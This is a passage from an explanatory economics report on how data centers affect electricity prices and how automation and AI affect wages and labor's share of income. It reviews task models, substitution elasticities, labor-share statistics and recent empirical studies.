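By then, utilities had lowered their forecasts, and PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts instead of 6,800, analysts told Howland (2026) in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. Earlier auctions still fix capacity prices until May 2029. In November, consumer advocates asked regulators to postpone the next regular auction, planned for December 9 to 15, until PJM removed data centers from the forecast. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026)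 reports that the market monitor also opposed going ahead, warning that data centers could add another $5 billion to $10 billion in costs. PJM's board answered that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable, and that the cap would keep costs from rising above current levels.

States can also set special tariffs for large users. Maryland's consumer advocate wants data centers to pay for grid upgrades in advance, bring new power plants with them, post collateral in case they leave, and cut their use in emergencies. The collateral would discourage phantom demand, because a developer with no firm plans would be reluctant to put up the money. But charging data centers only for grid upgrades may miss most of the cost. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026), a study of Texas, finds that data centers raise household bills more by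 pushing up wholesale prices than by requiring work on the grid.

### Pauses and caps

Other measures restrict data centers directly. Texas paused grid connections in August 2026, local governments elsewhere have temporarily banned new data centers, and several states are considering similar bans. A pause gives power plant builders time to catch up, but a local ban does little for people who share a grid with other states. Lapp said after the December 2025 auction that hardly any of the data centers behind Maryland's higher costs were in Maryland. If the state banned them, its residents would still pay the price set by demand in Virginia and Ohio.

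US senator Bernie Sanders has called for a hard cap on data centers. Noah Smith favors a legal limit in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, but his could be looser, as long as it left people enough land and energy.

A limit that stops anyone from building more data centers would let companies that already own them charge more for compute, so part of the benefit would go to the companies the law restrains. Customers would also pay more for anything AI produces. A tariff avoids this by letting data centers grow as long as they bring their own supply. That works for power, because companies can build more power plants, but not for land, because a data center that pays for its own solar farm still takes up the field.

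On present numbers, Smith's limit would have little effect for years. Data centers used about 1.7 percent of the world's electricity in 2025. If their use kept growing by 17 percent a year and total use by 3 percent, their share would reach a quarter in about 2046.

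## How automation can raise output while lowering wages or the labor share

Competition for electricity and land affects the prices people pay, but automation also affects what they earn, long before AI can do every kind of work. While machines can do only some tasks, a new machine that raises output may either raise or lower wages.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists usually study this stage with a task model. Korinek and Suh build theirs on Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) and on later work by Acemoglu and Restrepo. In these models, people can do every task but machines can do only some.

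When a machine takes over a task, firms need fewer people for each unit they make, which economists call displacement. But the product also gets cheaper, so buyers want more of it, and firms need more people for the tasks that remain.

Suppose the tailors of a small town can work a total of 100 hours a day and have no other trade. A coat takes an hour of cutting and an hour of sewing. Buyers from elsewhere take 50 coats a day at $40 each, and five more for every dollar the price falls. Without machines, the town makes 50 coats a day and each tailor earns $20 an hour. The table, which leaves out the cost of cloth, shows what happens when a machine can do the cutting.

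| Cost of cutting a coat by machine | Coats a day | Price of a coat | Hourly wage | Tailors' share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 50 | $40 | $20 | 100% |
| $19 | 60 | $38 | $19 | 83% |
| $15 | 100 | $30 | $15 | 50% |
| $10 | 100 | $30 | $20 | 67% |
| $4 | 100 | $30 | $26 | 87% |

A machine that cuts for $19 is barely cheaper than a tailor. At the old wage every workshop would use it and half the tailors' work would disappear, so tailors have to match its price. Output rises by 20 percent and their pay falls by 5 percent. As the machine gets cheaper, their pay keeps falling until the machine costs $15, when tailors do nothing but sew. From then on, the town can't make more than 100 coats, because sewing takes up all the tailors' available hours. Buyers go on paying $30 a coat, so any further fall in the machine's price goes to the tailors. When the machine costs $4, they earn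 30 percent more than before it came.

So a mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one, but only while the excellent machine can't sew. If it could also do an hour of a tailor's work for $4, nobody would pay a tailor more than $4 an hour.

New tasks can also restore demand for labor. Suppose the cutting machine costs $15 and buyers start paying $20 extra for an hour of hand embroidery. Workshops move people from sewing to embroidery until the wage reaches $20. The town then makes 75 coats a day, 25 of them embroidered, and the tailors' share of sales rises from 50 to 64 percent.

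In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo find that automation always reduces labor's share of the value produced. They also find that new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage always increase both labor's share and the demand for labor, which they call the reinstatement effect. According to *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, automation's effect on the demand for labor depends on whether the displacement of workers outweighs the demand created by higher productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their article to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth.

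New tasks may protect workers less against AI. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine basic tasks that already existed. Their example is prompt engineering, which combines deciding what one wants from an AI system, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If machines can do all the basic tasks, they can also do any new job that combines them.

### When pay rises but labor's share falls

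As Krugman's cheese factory illustrates, wages can rise while labor's share of output falls. How the two respond to AI depends on how easily it replaces people. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models an economy that produces output from physical capital and a mixture of labor and AI capital:

Y = K^α × [ H^ρ + (φ × a)^ρ ]^((1 − α) / ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 / σ

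Here K is physical capital such as buildings and vehicles, H is hours of work, a is AI capital and φ is its productivity. The exponent α is physical capital's share of income, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI. If physical capital and labor stay fixed, adding AI capital lowers the labor share when σ is above 1. It lowers wages only when σ is above 1/α, which is about 3 when α is 0.33. When σ is between 1 and 3, workers therefore earn more but receive a smaller share of total income.

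In the model's main case σ is 2, and AI accounts for about a fifth of the value that labor and AI produce together. The table applies the same formulas to other elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution between labor and AI | Output | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.4% | +2.1% | +3.4% |
| 1 | +1.4% | 0 | +1.4% |
| 2 | +1.4% | −1.0% | +0.35% |
| 5 | +1.4% | −1.6% | −0.3% |
| Perfect substitutes | +1.4% | −2.1% | −0.7% |

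*Effect of 10 percent more AI capital*

Wabenga Yango considers a fall in wages implausible because published estimates of the elasticity are well below 3. Most lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and even an estimate that economists use to explain the falling labor share is only about 1.3. But these figures measure how easily capital in general replaces labor, and direct estimates for AI are scarce. They also come from decades in which most machines needed operators. AGI would need none, so it belongs near the bottom of the table, where wages fall because, as Barnett argued, workers and AIs have to share buildings and vehicles until investors build more.

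Some workers' pay can also rise while others' falls, which an average wage doesn't show. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik divide workers into those AI can replace, such as routine coders and translators, those who build AI, and everyone else, such as nurses and managers. As AI becomes more productive, nurses' pay rises in line with output, and AI engineers' pay rises faster. Translators compete with AI directly, so their pay falls in absolute terms while the economy grows. If half the cost of producing AI goes to engineers, each doubling of AI's productivity quadruples their pay relative to translators' pay during the transition.

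None of this would show up in the labor share, because Jackson and Kanik assume that people produce AI, so all income in the model still goes to workers as long as AI companies compete. Because total output rises, a tax on the engineers could keep translators at their old standard of living. The tax rate would have to rise at first, and could later fall as the engineers became richer. If a monopoly controls AI, it charges more and sells less. Translators then lose less and engineers gain less, but total output is also lower than under competition.

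### How much automation wages can withstand

Korinek and Suh study what happens as machines take over one task after another until few or none remain for people. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. Machines can do every task that requires less than a certain amount of computation, and that threshold rises exponentially as computing improves. The economy needs all the tasks, and a lot of one can't easily make up for too little of another.

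In this model people keep a wage above the rent for a machine as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is the number of machines, L the number of workers and Φ the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines. When machines can do 50 tasks, each of those tasks gets 20 machines, and each of the others gets 2 workers. People are scarce where only they can work, so they earn much more than a machine. When machines can do 91 tasks, there are 11 machines for each of them. The other nine tasks would have slightly more than 11 workers each, so some workers do better by joining the machines. From then on, a worker earns the same as a machine.

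The wage begins to fall long before the economy reaches that point. The next table uses the same ratio of ten machines per worker and an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. It measures everything in units of what a worker could produce with no machines.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
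| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

As automation increases, output never falls and the labor share never rises, while the wage rises almost fivefold and then returns to its starting level. Early on, automation puts idle machines to use and lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks. Later, there are too many people for those tasks. Going from 70 to 90 percent automation raises output by half and cuts the wage by three quarters.

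Wages drop more suddenly if tasks depend on each other more closely. Korinek and Suh find that when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2, wages climb steeply for years until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and then fall by about 85 percent.

### The race between automation and investment

The table keeps the number of machines constant, but automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them. The more machines there are per worker, the more tasks can be automated before workers stop being scarce. With ten machines per worker, the limit is 91 percent of tasks, and with 99 it is 99 percent. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which eventually lowers wages, and investment, which raises them.

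If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, investment can keep pace with automation and wages can keep rising. What happens to wages depends on the percentage of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, wages grow by 2 percent a year in the long run if machines take over 1 percent, and by 10 percent if they take over 5. Wage growth peaks at 18 percent a year, when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks annually. Above 9 percent, investment can't keep up with automation and wage growth slows. At 15 percent, wages grow by only 6 percent a year, and above 18 percent they fall to the cost of renting a machine and stay there.

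Korinek and Suh write that the labor share approaches one in the range between 9 and 18 percent. This looks like a slip, since the labor share must fall toward zero if wages grow by 6 percent a year while the economy grows by 18 percent.

The order of events in the model is more credible than the speeds, because the very high growth rates come from an assumption about how productive machines are. The assumption is that in a fully automated economy, a unit of capital yields half its own value in output every year, before wear and tear. If it yielded 30 percent instead, the same formulas would give long-run growth of 8 percent, and wages would stop rising once machines took over 8 percent of the remaining tasks a year.

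Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. They take the dates for AGI from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that it might arrive in 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year, without end | Grows about 2% a year | Rise indefinitely, almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
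| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, but some always remain | Grows more slowly once the bout is over | Collapse, then start recovering around year 9 |

The simulations start with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving 66 percent of income. The implied starting wage is 1.4 units of output, and it falls 64 percent, to 0.5, in the collapse. In the two AGI scenarios, the wage then stays at 0.5 while the economy doubles about every four years. Saving more can't prevent this, because once machines can do every task, adding more of them no longer makes people scarce.

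The recovery in the last scenario depends on some tasks never becoming automatable. Korinek and Suh give a reason to doubt that technology alone would leave any such tasks. A human brain has finite computing power, so the complexity of the tasks people can do is probably limited. Even if some tasks remained, scarce land or minerals would end the recovery, as in the version of their model with a fixed factor.

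The main model also assumes that every worker can do the hardest tasks. In an extension, people differ in the most complex task they can manage. Once machines can do everything a worker can, that worker earns only what a machine earns, while workers who can do harder tasks than machines can earn more and more. If hard tasks never run out, these few workers keep getting richer, but their share of the workforce shrinks towards zero. Workers who invested the most in training lose the most when machines match their abilities.

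Compute could be a temporary exception to the rule that all capital earns the same return. Suppose new software can suddenly do a tenth of all tasks, but nobody has built the computers to run it. The first computers earn as much as the workers they replace, and wages fall as owners add more. Once computers do all of those tasks, each additional computer raises wages, and the rent for compute falls until it matches the return on other capital. Chip rents in 2026 may be high because there aren't yet enough computers to do all the tasks that software can do. If so, those rents don't show what compute will cost later.

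### Jobs reserved for people

A society could reserve some tasks for people even after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", and their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, a reserved task has the same effect as one that machines can't do. With ten machines per worker, people stay scarce if society reserves more than 9 percent of tasks for them. With 99 machines per worker, slightly more than 1 percent is enough.

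Reserving some tasks for people could support very high pay. Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameters imply that if people kept 10 percent of tasks forever, wages would eventually settle at almost ten times their starting level. Output would stop growing at about twelve times its starting level, because the economy would run short of the work that only people were allowed to do.

These gains depend on the rest of the economy needing more of the reserved work as it grows. Restrepo, by contrast, counts judging among the kinds of work that an economy can grow without expanding. Suppose a court system handles 1,000 cases a day and still handles 1,000 after output has grown a hundredfold. Reserving the courts for people then protects judges' jobs, but it doesn't create a shortage of workers elsewhere or raise a truck driver's pay.

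It may also be hard to keep jobs for people indefinitely. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, lists eight reasons why some human work could outlast AGI. He expects four to fade: the time it takes to build and install machines, know-how that isn't written down, customers' distrust of AI, and laws that require a person. Doctors and lawyers might for a while act as a "human veneer", passing on an AI's advice under their own names. The other four are rooted more deeply in what people value. Some clients want a therapist who has actually suffered, fans want to watch human athletes, many religions require a human priest, and only people can say whether AI is acting as people wish.

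Like Restrepo, Korinek thinks that much of this demand will decline as AI improves. For example, defendants might demand AI judges if those judges made visibly fairer decisions. He answers Noah Smith with Samuelson's point that the gains from trade can shrink as technology changes.

### Slowing automation down

Korinek and Suh also calculate how fast a government would let firms automate if it cared only about wage growth. In their calibration, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government does not need to intervene for the first 14 years, because technology advances no faster than that rate. It then slows automation, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing.

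At first this reduces output only slightly, but the loss grows to almost 100 percent of what the economy could produce with full automation. As long as people are scarce, machines earn a lower return than they would in a fully automated economy, so investors build fewer of them and output falls further behind each year.

Full automation with a transfer to workers could leave everyone better off. In the model, each worker loses 0.9 units of output when wages collapse. With ten units of capital per worker, the fully automated economy produces 5.5 units of output per worker, and replacing the lost wages takes 16 percent of that. With a hundred units of capital per worker, it takes less than 2 percent. Korinek likewise proposes giving workers a small part of the additional output, and warns that the politics could be difficult. Unlike wages, a transfer needs political approval, so the case for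 slowing automation is strongest if workers can't count on receiving it.

A government would also have to know which side of the peak the economy is on. In the example with ten machines per worker, limiting automation would hold wages down if machines could do 50 percent of tasks but protect wages if they could do 80 percent.

### Whether today's labor share is too high for workers' own good

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that the labor share in rich countries is still high enough that more automation raises pay. The wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per hour. If doubling both labor and capital doubles output, output per hour depends only on the labor share and the amount of capital per hour of work. For a given amount of capital per hour, there is a labor share at which the wage is highest. Automation that reduces the labor share raises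 the wage if the share is above that level, because the gain in output more than makes up for the smaller share, and lowers the wage if the share is already below it.

In Korinek and Suh's model, with the ten machines per worker used in the table, the wage peaks when labor receives 65 percent of income. With a hundred machines per worker, it would peak when labor receives about 55 percent.

Autor and Kausik apply the argument to data from the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and nine other European countries. They estimate that the labor share is above the wage-maximizing level in all twelve, so lowering it would raise wages, least in Italy and most in Denmark. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labor share would raise the average wage by 2.4 percent. If output is $50 an hour and labor receives 60 percent of it, the share would drop to 59.4 percent and the wage would rise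 from $30 to $30.72. This would require output per hour to grow by 3.4 percent.

They calculate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16 percent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. Higher productivity and more capital per worker explain most of the rest. In the other eleven countries, labor's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021. By the same method, that rise reduced wage growth by an amount equal to 6 percent of their actual wage growth.

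The estimates depend on a questionable feature of the formula. In its simplest version, with an elasticity of 1, the wage is

w = λ × A × k^(1 − λ)

where λ is the labor share, A is productivity and k is capital per hour of work. If k is $200 and λ is 60 percent, reducing the share by 1 percent raises the wage by 2.2 percent. But if we count the same capital as 2 units of $100, the wage falls by 0.6 percent. The answers differ because the formula assumes that changing the labor share leaves output unchanged when there is exactly one unit of capital per hour, so the result depends on whether a unit means $1 or $100. The proof that a best share exists doesn't have this problem, but the finding that twelve countries are above it does. The full estimates also use an approximation that is accurate only if the elasticity is close to 1. For the United States they put it at 0.92, and for the other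 countries at 0.72 with a wide margin of error.

Autor and Kausik point out that the argument requires competitive markets. If labor's share falls because firms gain market power, workers get a smaller share of output without the increase in output that automation would bring, so their pay drops. The result also concerns average pay, which can rise even as people in particular jobs lose.

Even if the estimates are right, they describe small changes from the labor shares of recent decades and can't be extended to full automation. With a fixed amount of capital per worker, a labor share of zero means a wage of zero, so at some point further automation must lower pay. But capital could keep growing, as in Restrepo's model, where labor's share shrinks towards zero while the wage stays level.

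## What the data show about labor's share of income

American workers' pay has risen for a generation while their share of income has shrunk. Between the end of 2000 and 2026, output per hour rose 66 percent and hourly pay rose 25 percent after inflation, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Labor's share of income is now the lowest on record. But it began falling long before modern AI, and economists still disagree about why it fell and how much of the fall comes from how statisticians count income.

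### Labor's share in official statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compares the pay and benefits of people who work in nonfarm businesses with the value those businesses produce. The Commerce Department compares employees' pay and benefits with all the income generated in the country. That income is about $33 trillion a year, so each percentage point is worth about $330 billion. The table shows both measures alongside figures for Turkey and the world.

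| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| US, businesses outside farming | 63.9% (early 2000) | 53.0% (third quarter of 2026) |
| US, employees' pay in all income | About 58% (1970 peak) | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Turkey, employees' pay | 32.7% (2005) | 34.5% (third quarter of 2026) |
| World, including the self-employed | 53.0% (2014) | 52.4% (2024) |

The business figure for 2000 comes from Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). The 2026 figure, 53.0 percent, comes from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which reports that it is the lowest since 1947. The 2026 figure will probably be revised. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the second quarter at 52.8 percent, so if 53.0 percent is a record low, the Bureau must have since revised the second-quarter figure upward.

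The fall in labor's share explains most of the gap between growth in American pay and growth in output per hour. By itself, the drop from 63.9 to 53.0 percent would turn a 66 percent gain in output per hour into a 38 percent gain in pay, since 1.66 × 53.0 / 63.9 is about 1.38. Measured pay rose only 25 percent, and the remaining difference arises mostly because the government adjusts pay for consumer prices and output for the prices businesses charge.

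Worldwide, the decline is much smaller, according to figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, cited in World Socialist Web Site's *International Labour Organization reports declining share of global income for workers* (2025). TUAC (2026), which represents trade unions at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, cites an ILO estimate that labor's share of income fell by 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024. In those years, output per hour rose 58 percent and labor income rose 53 percent, according to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024).

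Labor's share of income varies widely between countries. Kıvanç (2026), in *Ücretin GSYH’deki payı Türkiye’de %34,5, dünyada %53*, lists ILO figures of 62.9 percent for Germany, 55.8 for the United States, 51.3 for China and 29.6 for Ireland. Ireland's share is so low largely because foreign companies book their profits there. Turkey's share fell from 40.2 percent in 2016 to 26.1 in 2022, then rose to 36.9 in 2024, most likely because pay lagged behind very high inflation and then caught up. Automation doesn't reverse like that, so a few years of data from one country are weak evidence about technology's effect on labor's share.

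Inflation also contributed to the latest American decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in the business sector rose 3.5 percent, output per hour rose 2.1 percent, and the prices businesses charged rose 4.7 percent. Pay would have had to rise about 6.9 percent to keep labor's share constant. Instead, the share fell 1.7 percentage points, or about 3 percent of its level. Roughly a third of that fall came from pay rising more slowly than prices.

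Energy prices may explain part of the fall in labor's share. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3 percent in the second quarter but only 3.6 percent excluding food and energy, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Oil and gas producers employ few people, so labor's share tends to fall when fuel gets more expensive, regardless of what happens with AI.

### What counts as labor income

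Self-employed people earn a single income from their work and their capital, and statisticians have to split it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes they earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same sector. If the owner of a salon makes $100,000 from 2,000 hours of work and employees average $40 an hour, $80,000 of her income counts as pay and $20,000 as a return on capital. The Commerce Department's measure counts none of her income as employees' pay. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated that about a third of the published American decline up to then came from understating what the self-employed earn by working.

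Turkey's official figure also leaves out the self-employed, while the ILO adds an estimate for them. Kıvanç compares Turkey's 34.5 percent with a world average of 53 percent, but part of that difference comes from the definitions.

Tax rules also make it harder to separate labor income from profit. Many American law firms and hedge funds pass their profits directly to their partners, who pay personal income tax on them. A partner who makes $2 million this way may have earned most of it by working, but the Commerce Department records it as profit. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, told the Wall Street Journal that this explains only part of the decline in labor's share. She thinks the main cause is that workers lack the leverage to push up their pay.

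Rising rents can lower labor's share of income even when no employer replaces a worker, because housing produces income with almost no labor. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which wages are 55. If rents rise by 5 and nothing else changes, income becomes 105 and labor's share drops from 55 to 52.4 percent. National accounts also include the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Matthew Rognlie (2015) found that housing accounts for the whole long-run increase in capital's share of income in rich countries since 1948. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure, which leaves out owner-occupied housing, has still reached a record low.

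Both American measures also include income that only replaces worn-out equipment. If a country produces 100, pays workers 60 and needs 15 for replacements, workers get 60 percent of gross income but 70.6 percent of net income, the 85 left after replacements. If replacements rise to 20 and wages fall to 58, labor's gross share falls to 58 percent while its net share rises to 72.5 percent. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so building data centers widens the gap between the gross and net shares.

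But depreciation can't explain all of the recent decline. The Commerce Department subtracts depreciation before reporting corporate profits, and domestic profits still rose from 9 percent of national income in the year before the pandemic to a record 13.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

How statisticians count intangible capital, such as software and research, affects labor's measured share most. Suppose a firm sells goods worth 100 and pays 60 to factory workers and 10 to programmers who write its software. If statisticians treat the software as a running cost, output is 100 and labor's share is 70 percent. If they treat it as an investment, like a machine the firm built for itself, output is 110 and labor's share is 63.6 percent, even though nobody's pay has changed. The Commerce Department now uses the investment method for software and research. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis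 and Yu Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that without this accounting change, the long-run American labor share would not have declined.

That finding suggests that firms' growing investment in software and research played a large part in the decline of labor's share. The decline is still real, because a firm's owners collect the income its software earns after the programmers have been paid. AI models are a new example of the same kind of asset.

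### Rival explanations for the decline

In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) found that labor's share had fallen by about five percentage points worldwide since the early 1980s, and that it tended to fall more in countries where the price of capital goods fell faster. From this pattern they estimated that cheaper computers and machinery explain roughly half of the decline. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* takes their data as a sign that capital has become easier to substitute for labor. Karabarbounis and Neiman's own explanation, however, requires only that capital became cheaper and that it was already easy enough to substitute for labor.

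In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2020) studied individual firms using US census records going back to 1982. Suppose one firm pays workers 70 percent of the value it adds and another, more profitable firm pays 40 percent. If each produces half of an industry's output, labor's share is 55 percent. If the profitable firm grows to 70 percent of the industry, labor's share drops to 49 percent, even though each firm still pays workers the same share of the value it adds. Autor and colleagues found that most of the decline in labor's share in the US came from such shifts between firms, and that it fell furthest in industries where a few firms gained the most market share.

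Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasize machines that take over tasks. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), they compared American local labor markets whose industries were more or less exposed to industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of adults with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. These estimates measure employment and pay rather than labor's share of income, and robots were too rare in those years to explain much of the fall in that share by themselves. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), they studied automation more broadly and attributed 50 to 70 percent of the change in relative wages over four decades to automation displacing workers from routine tasks.

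Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020) argue in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* that workers lost income they used to win from profitable employers. They measured how much more people earned than similar workers elsewhere because they belonged to a union, worked for a large firm, or worked in a high-paying industry. These extra earnings fell from about 12 percent of net output in nonfinancial companies in the early 1980s to about 6 percent in the 2010s, enough to account for the whole decline in labor's share in that sector.

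Taken at face value, the published estimates add up to more than the whole decline. They attribute half of it to cheaper machines, all of it to workers' weaker bargaining power, and all of it again to changes in how software is accounted for. The studies cover different periods and sectors, but their explanations also overlap. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found that French manufacturers that bought robots reduced labor's share of their own output and grew at the expense of their competitors. A researcher using firm-level data would classify much of that as the rise of profitable firms, although robots triggered it.

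Some of the explanations conflict. If cheap computers were the main cause, labor's share should have fallen wherever firms buy them, but it rose slightly in eleven of the twelve countries that Autor and Kausik studied. The United States has weaker unions than many of those countries, which better fits Stansbury and Summers's explanation. It also has more of the world's most profitable technology companies, which fits the superstar explanation. Karabarbounis adds that governments around the world have cut taxes on capital, which makes a machine cheaper relative to a worker even if the machine's price stays the same.

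Stansbury and Summers use unemployment to try to distinguish a loss of worker power from a rise in firms' power over their customers. A firm that gains power over its customers raises its prices and sells less, so it needs fewer workers. If workers lose power instead, hiring becomes cheaper and unemployment can stay low without setting off inflation, as it did in the late 2010s. The evidence is only suggestive, because other factors also kept inflation low in those years.

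### How easily capital replaces labor

The argument about cheaper machines depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. In the standard formula, capital's share of income is proportional to

r^(1 − σ)

where r is the cost of using a machine relative to the price of what it makes and σ is the elasticity. As with AI and labor, cheaper machines therefore lower labor's share only if σ is above 1. The table assumes that labor starts with 64 percent of income and that machines become 25 percent cheaper.

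| Elasticity | Labor's share afterward |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70.6% |
| 0.5 | 68.8% |
| 0.9 | 65.0% |
| 1 | 64.0% |
| 1.25 | 61.3% |
| 1.5 | 58.4% |

Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate an elasticity of about 1.25, which is high enough for their explanation to work. Autor and Kausik cite a range of 0.5 to 1.5 from earlier reviews. Within that range, cheaper machines could raise labor's share by five points or lower it by almost six.

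*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek, Irsova and Kolcunova, 2022), the largest review, supports the lower estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. It collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. The average fell to 0.3 after corrections for weaknesses in how some studies estimate the elasticity and for publication bias, which arises because researchers are less likely to publish results that look implausible or insignificant.

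One of those weaknesses is comparing countries with each other, which tends to produce higher estimates. Karabarbounis and Neiman compared countries because doing so captures slow changes that yearly data miss, and firms need time to reorganize around new machines. But countries where capital became cheap may also have changed in other ways that hurt workers. If the estimate of 0.3 is right, cheaper machines have been raising labor's share, and something else must have lowered it by even more.

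A low elasticity is consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation. The elasticity describes what happens when machines get cheaper but still do the same kinds of work. A cheaper forklift still needs a driver, so a warehouse that buys twice as many forklifts needs more drivers. A forklift that drives itself takes over the driver's task, so labor's share can fall even if the elasticity for ordinary machines is 0.3.

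Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor may not apply to AI that can do every task, mainly because they come from decades when most machines needed operators. A warehouse with more forklifts than drivers gains little from another forklift, but the gains from adding AI that can both drive and manage aren't limited by the number of workers. The elasticity of substitution between such AI and labor could be very high even in an economy where ordinary machines still need operators.

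Wabenga Yango makes room for this by giving AI its own elasticity. In that model, labor's share of output is

(1 − physical capital's share) × (1 − AI's part of what remains)

If 33 percent of income goes to physical capital and 20.6 percent of the remainder goes to AI, labor receives 53 percent. If AI's share of the remainder doubled, labor's share would fall to 39 percent while physical capital's stayed at 33 percent. A century of data on factories and trucks could therefore show a stable share for physical capital and still be of little use in predicting how AI will change capital's total share.

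### What AI has done to jobs and pay

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, is the source of the payroll evidence that claywren cited against Oks. Young workers' employment fell in AI-exposed jobs relative to less exposed jobs even within the same firm, so a firm-wide hiring freeze can't explain the drop. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do the work for them, and pay changed much less than employment.

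The OECD finds that since early 2024, unemployment among young Americans has risen relative to that of the wider working-age population, both for college graduates and for people without degrees. Of the countries it analyzed, only the United States and Canada show this pattern for nongraduates. People without degrees are less likely to have jobs writing code or answering emails, which AI can do, so something besides AI is probably making it harder to get a first job.

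In Denmark, by contrast, workers who used chatbots saw no noticeable change in their earnings or hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records of earnings and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their time on average. The records run only to 2024, when most people used AI to draft or look up text, so they don't cover the more capable systems that followed.

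There is less evidence from individual firms. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that the adoption rate among these large American companies has more than quadrupled from 5 percent in 2022, rising fastest in technology. Technology firms with more employees tend to be further along in adopting AI, but large firms can more easily afford to reorganize their work, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs. According to the study, productivity can fall at first while a company reorganizes, which would delay any effect on pay.

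*From Clerks to Agentic-AI* (2026) finds no clear link between how heavily financial firms automate and how much they spend on each employee. The estimated effect is 0.011, with a margin of error of about 0.043 either way. This result is about pay per employee, which can stay constant while labor's share of income falls, as in Krugman's cheese factory.

Karabarbounis argues that a fall in labor's share could also fail to show up in employment figures, because AI can do some tasks that highly paid people used to do. A computer science graduate who takes a job at $70,000 instead of $110,000 still counts as employed, but labor income is $40,000 lower. He thinks AI may already be reducing labor's share this way, even if it hasn't slowed job growth. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect hasn't yet been measured.

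National productivity figures don't suggest that AI has replaced workers on a large scale. If firms were getting the same output from far fewer people, output per hour should be growing faster than it is. The Tribune reports that American output per hour has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.1 percent average since 1947.

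Firms in other rich countries use much the same AI, yet in most OECD countries labor costs per unit of output rose faster than profits per unit between early 2025 and early 2026, according to the OECD. Pay there was still catching up after the inflation of the early 2020s, which may hide an effect of AI. But the comparison suggests that the recent decline in labor's share in the United States has more to do with firms selling AI than with firms using it.

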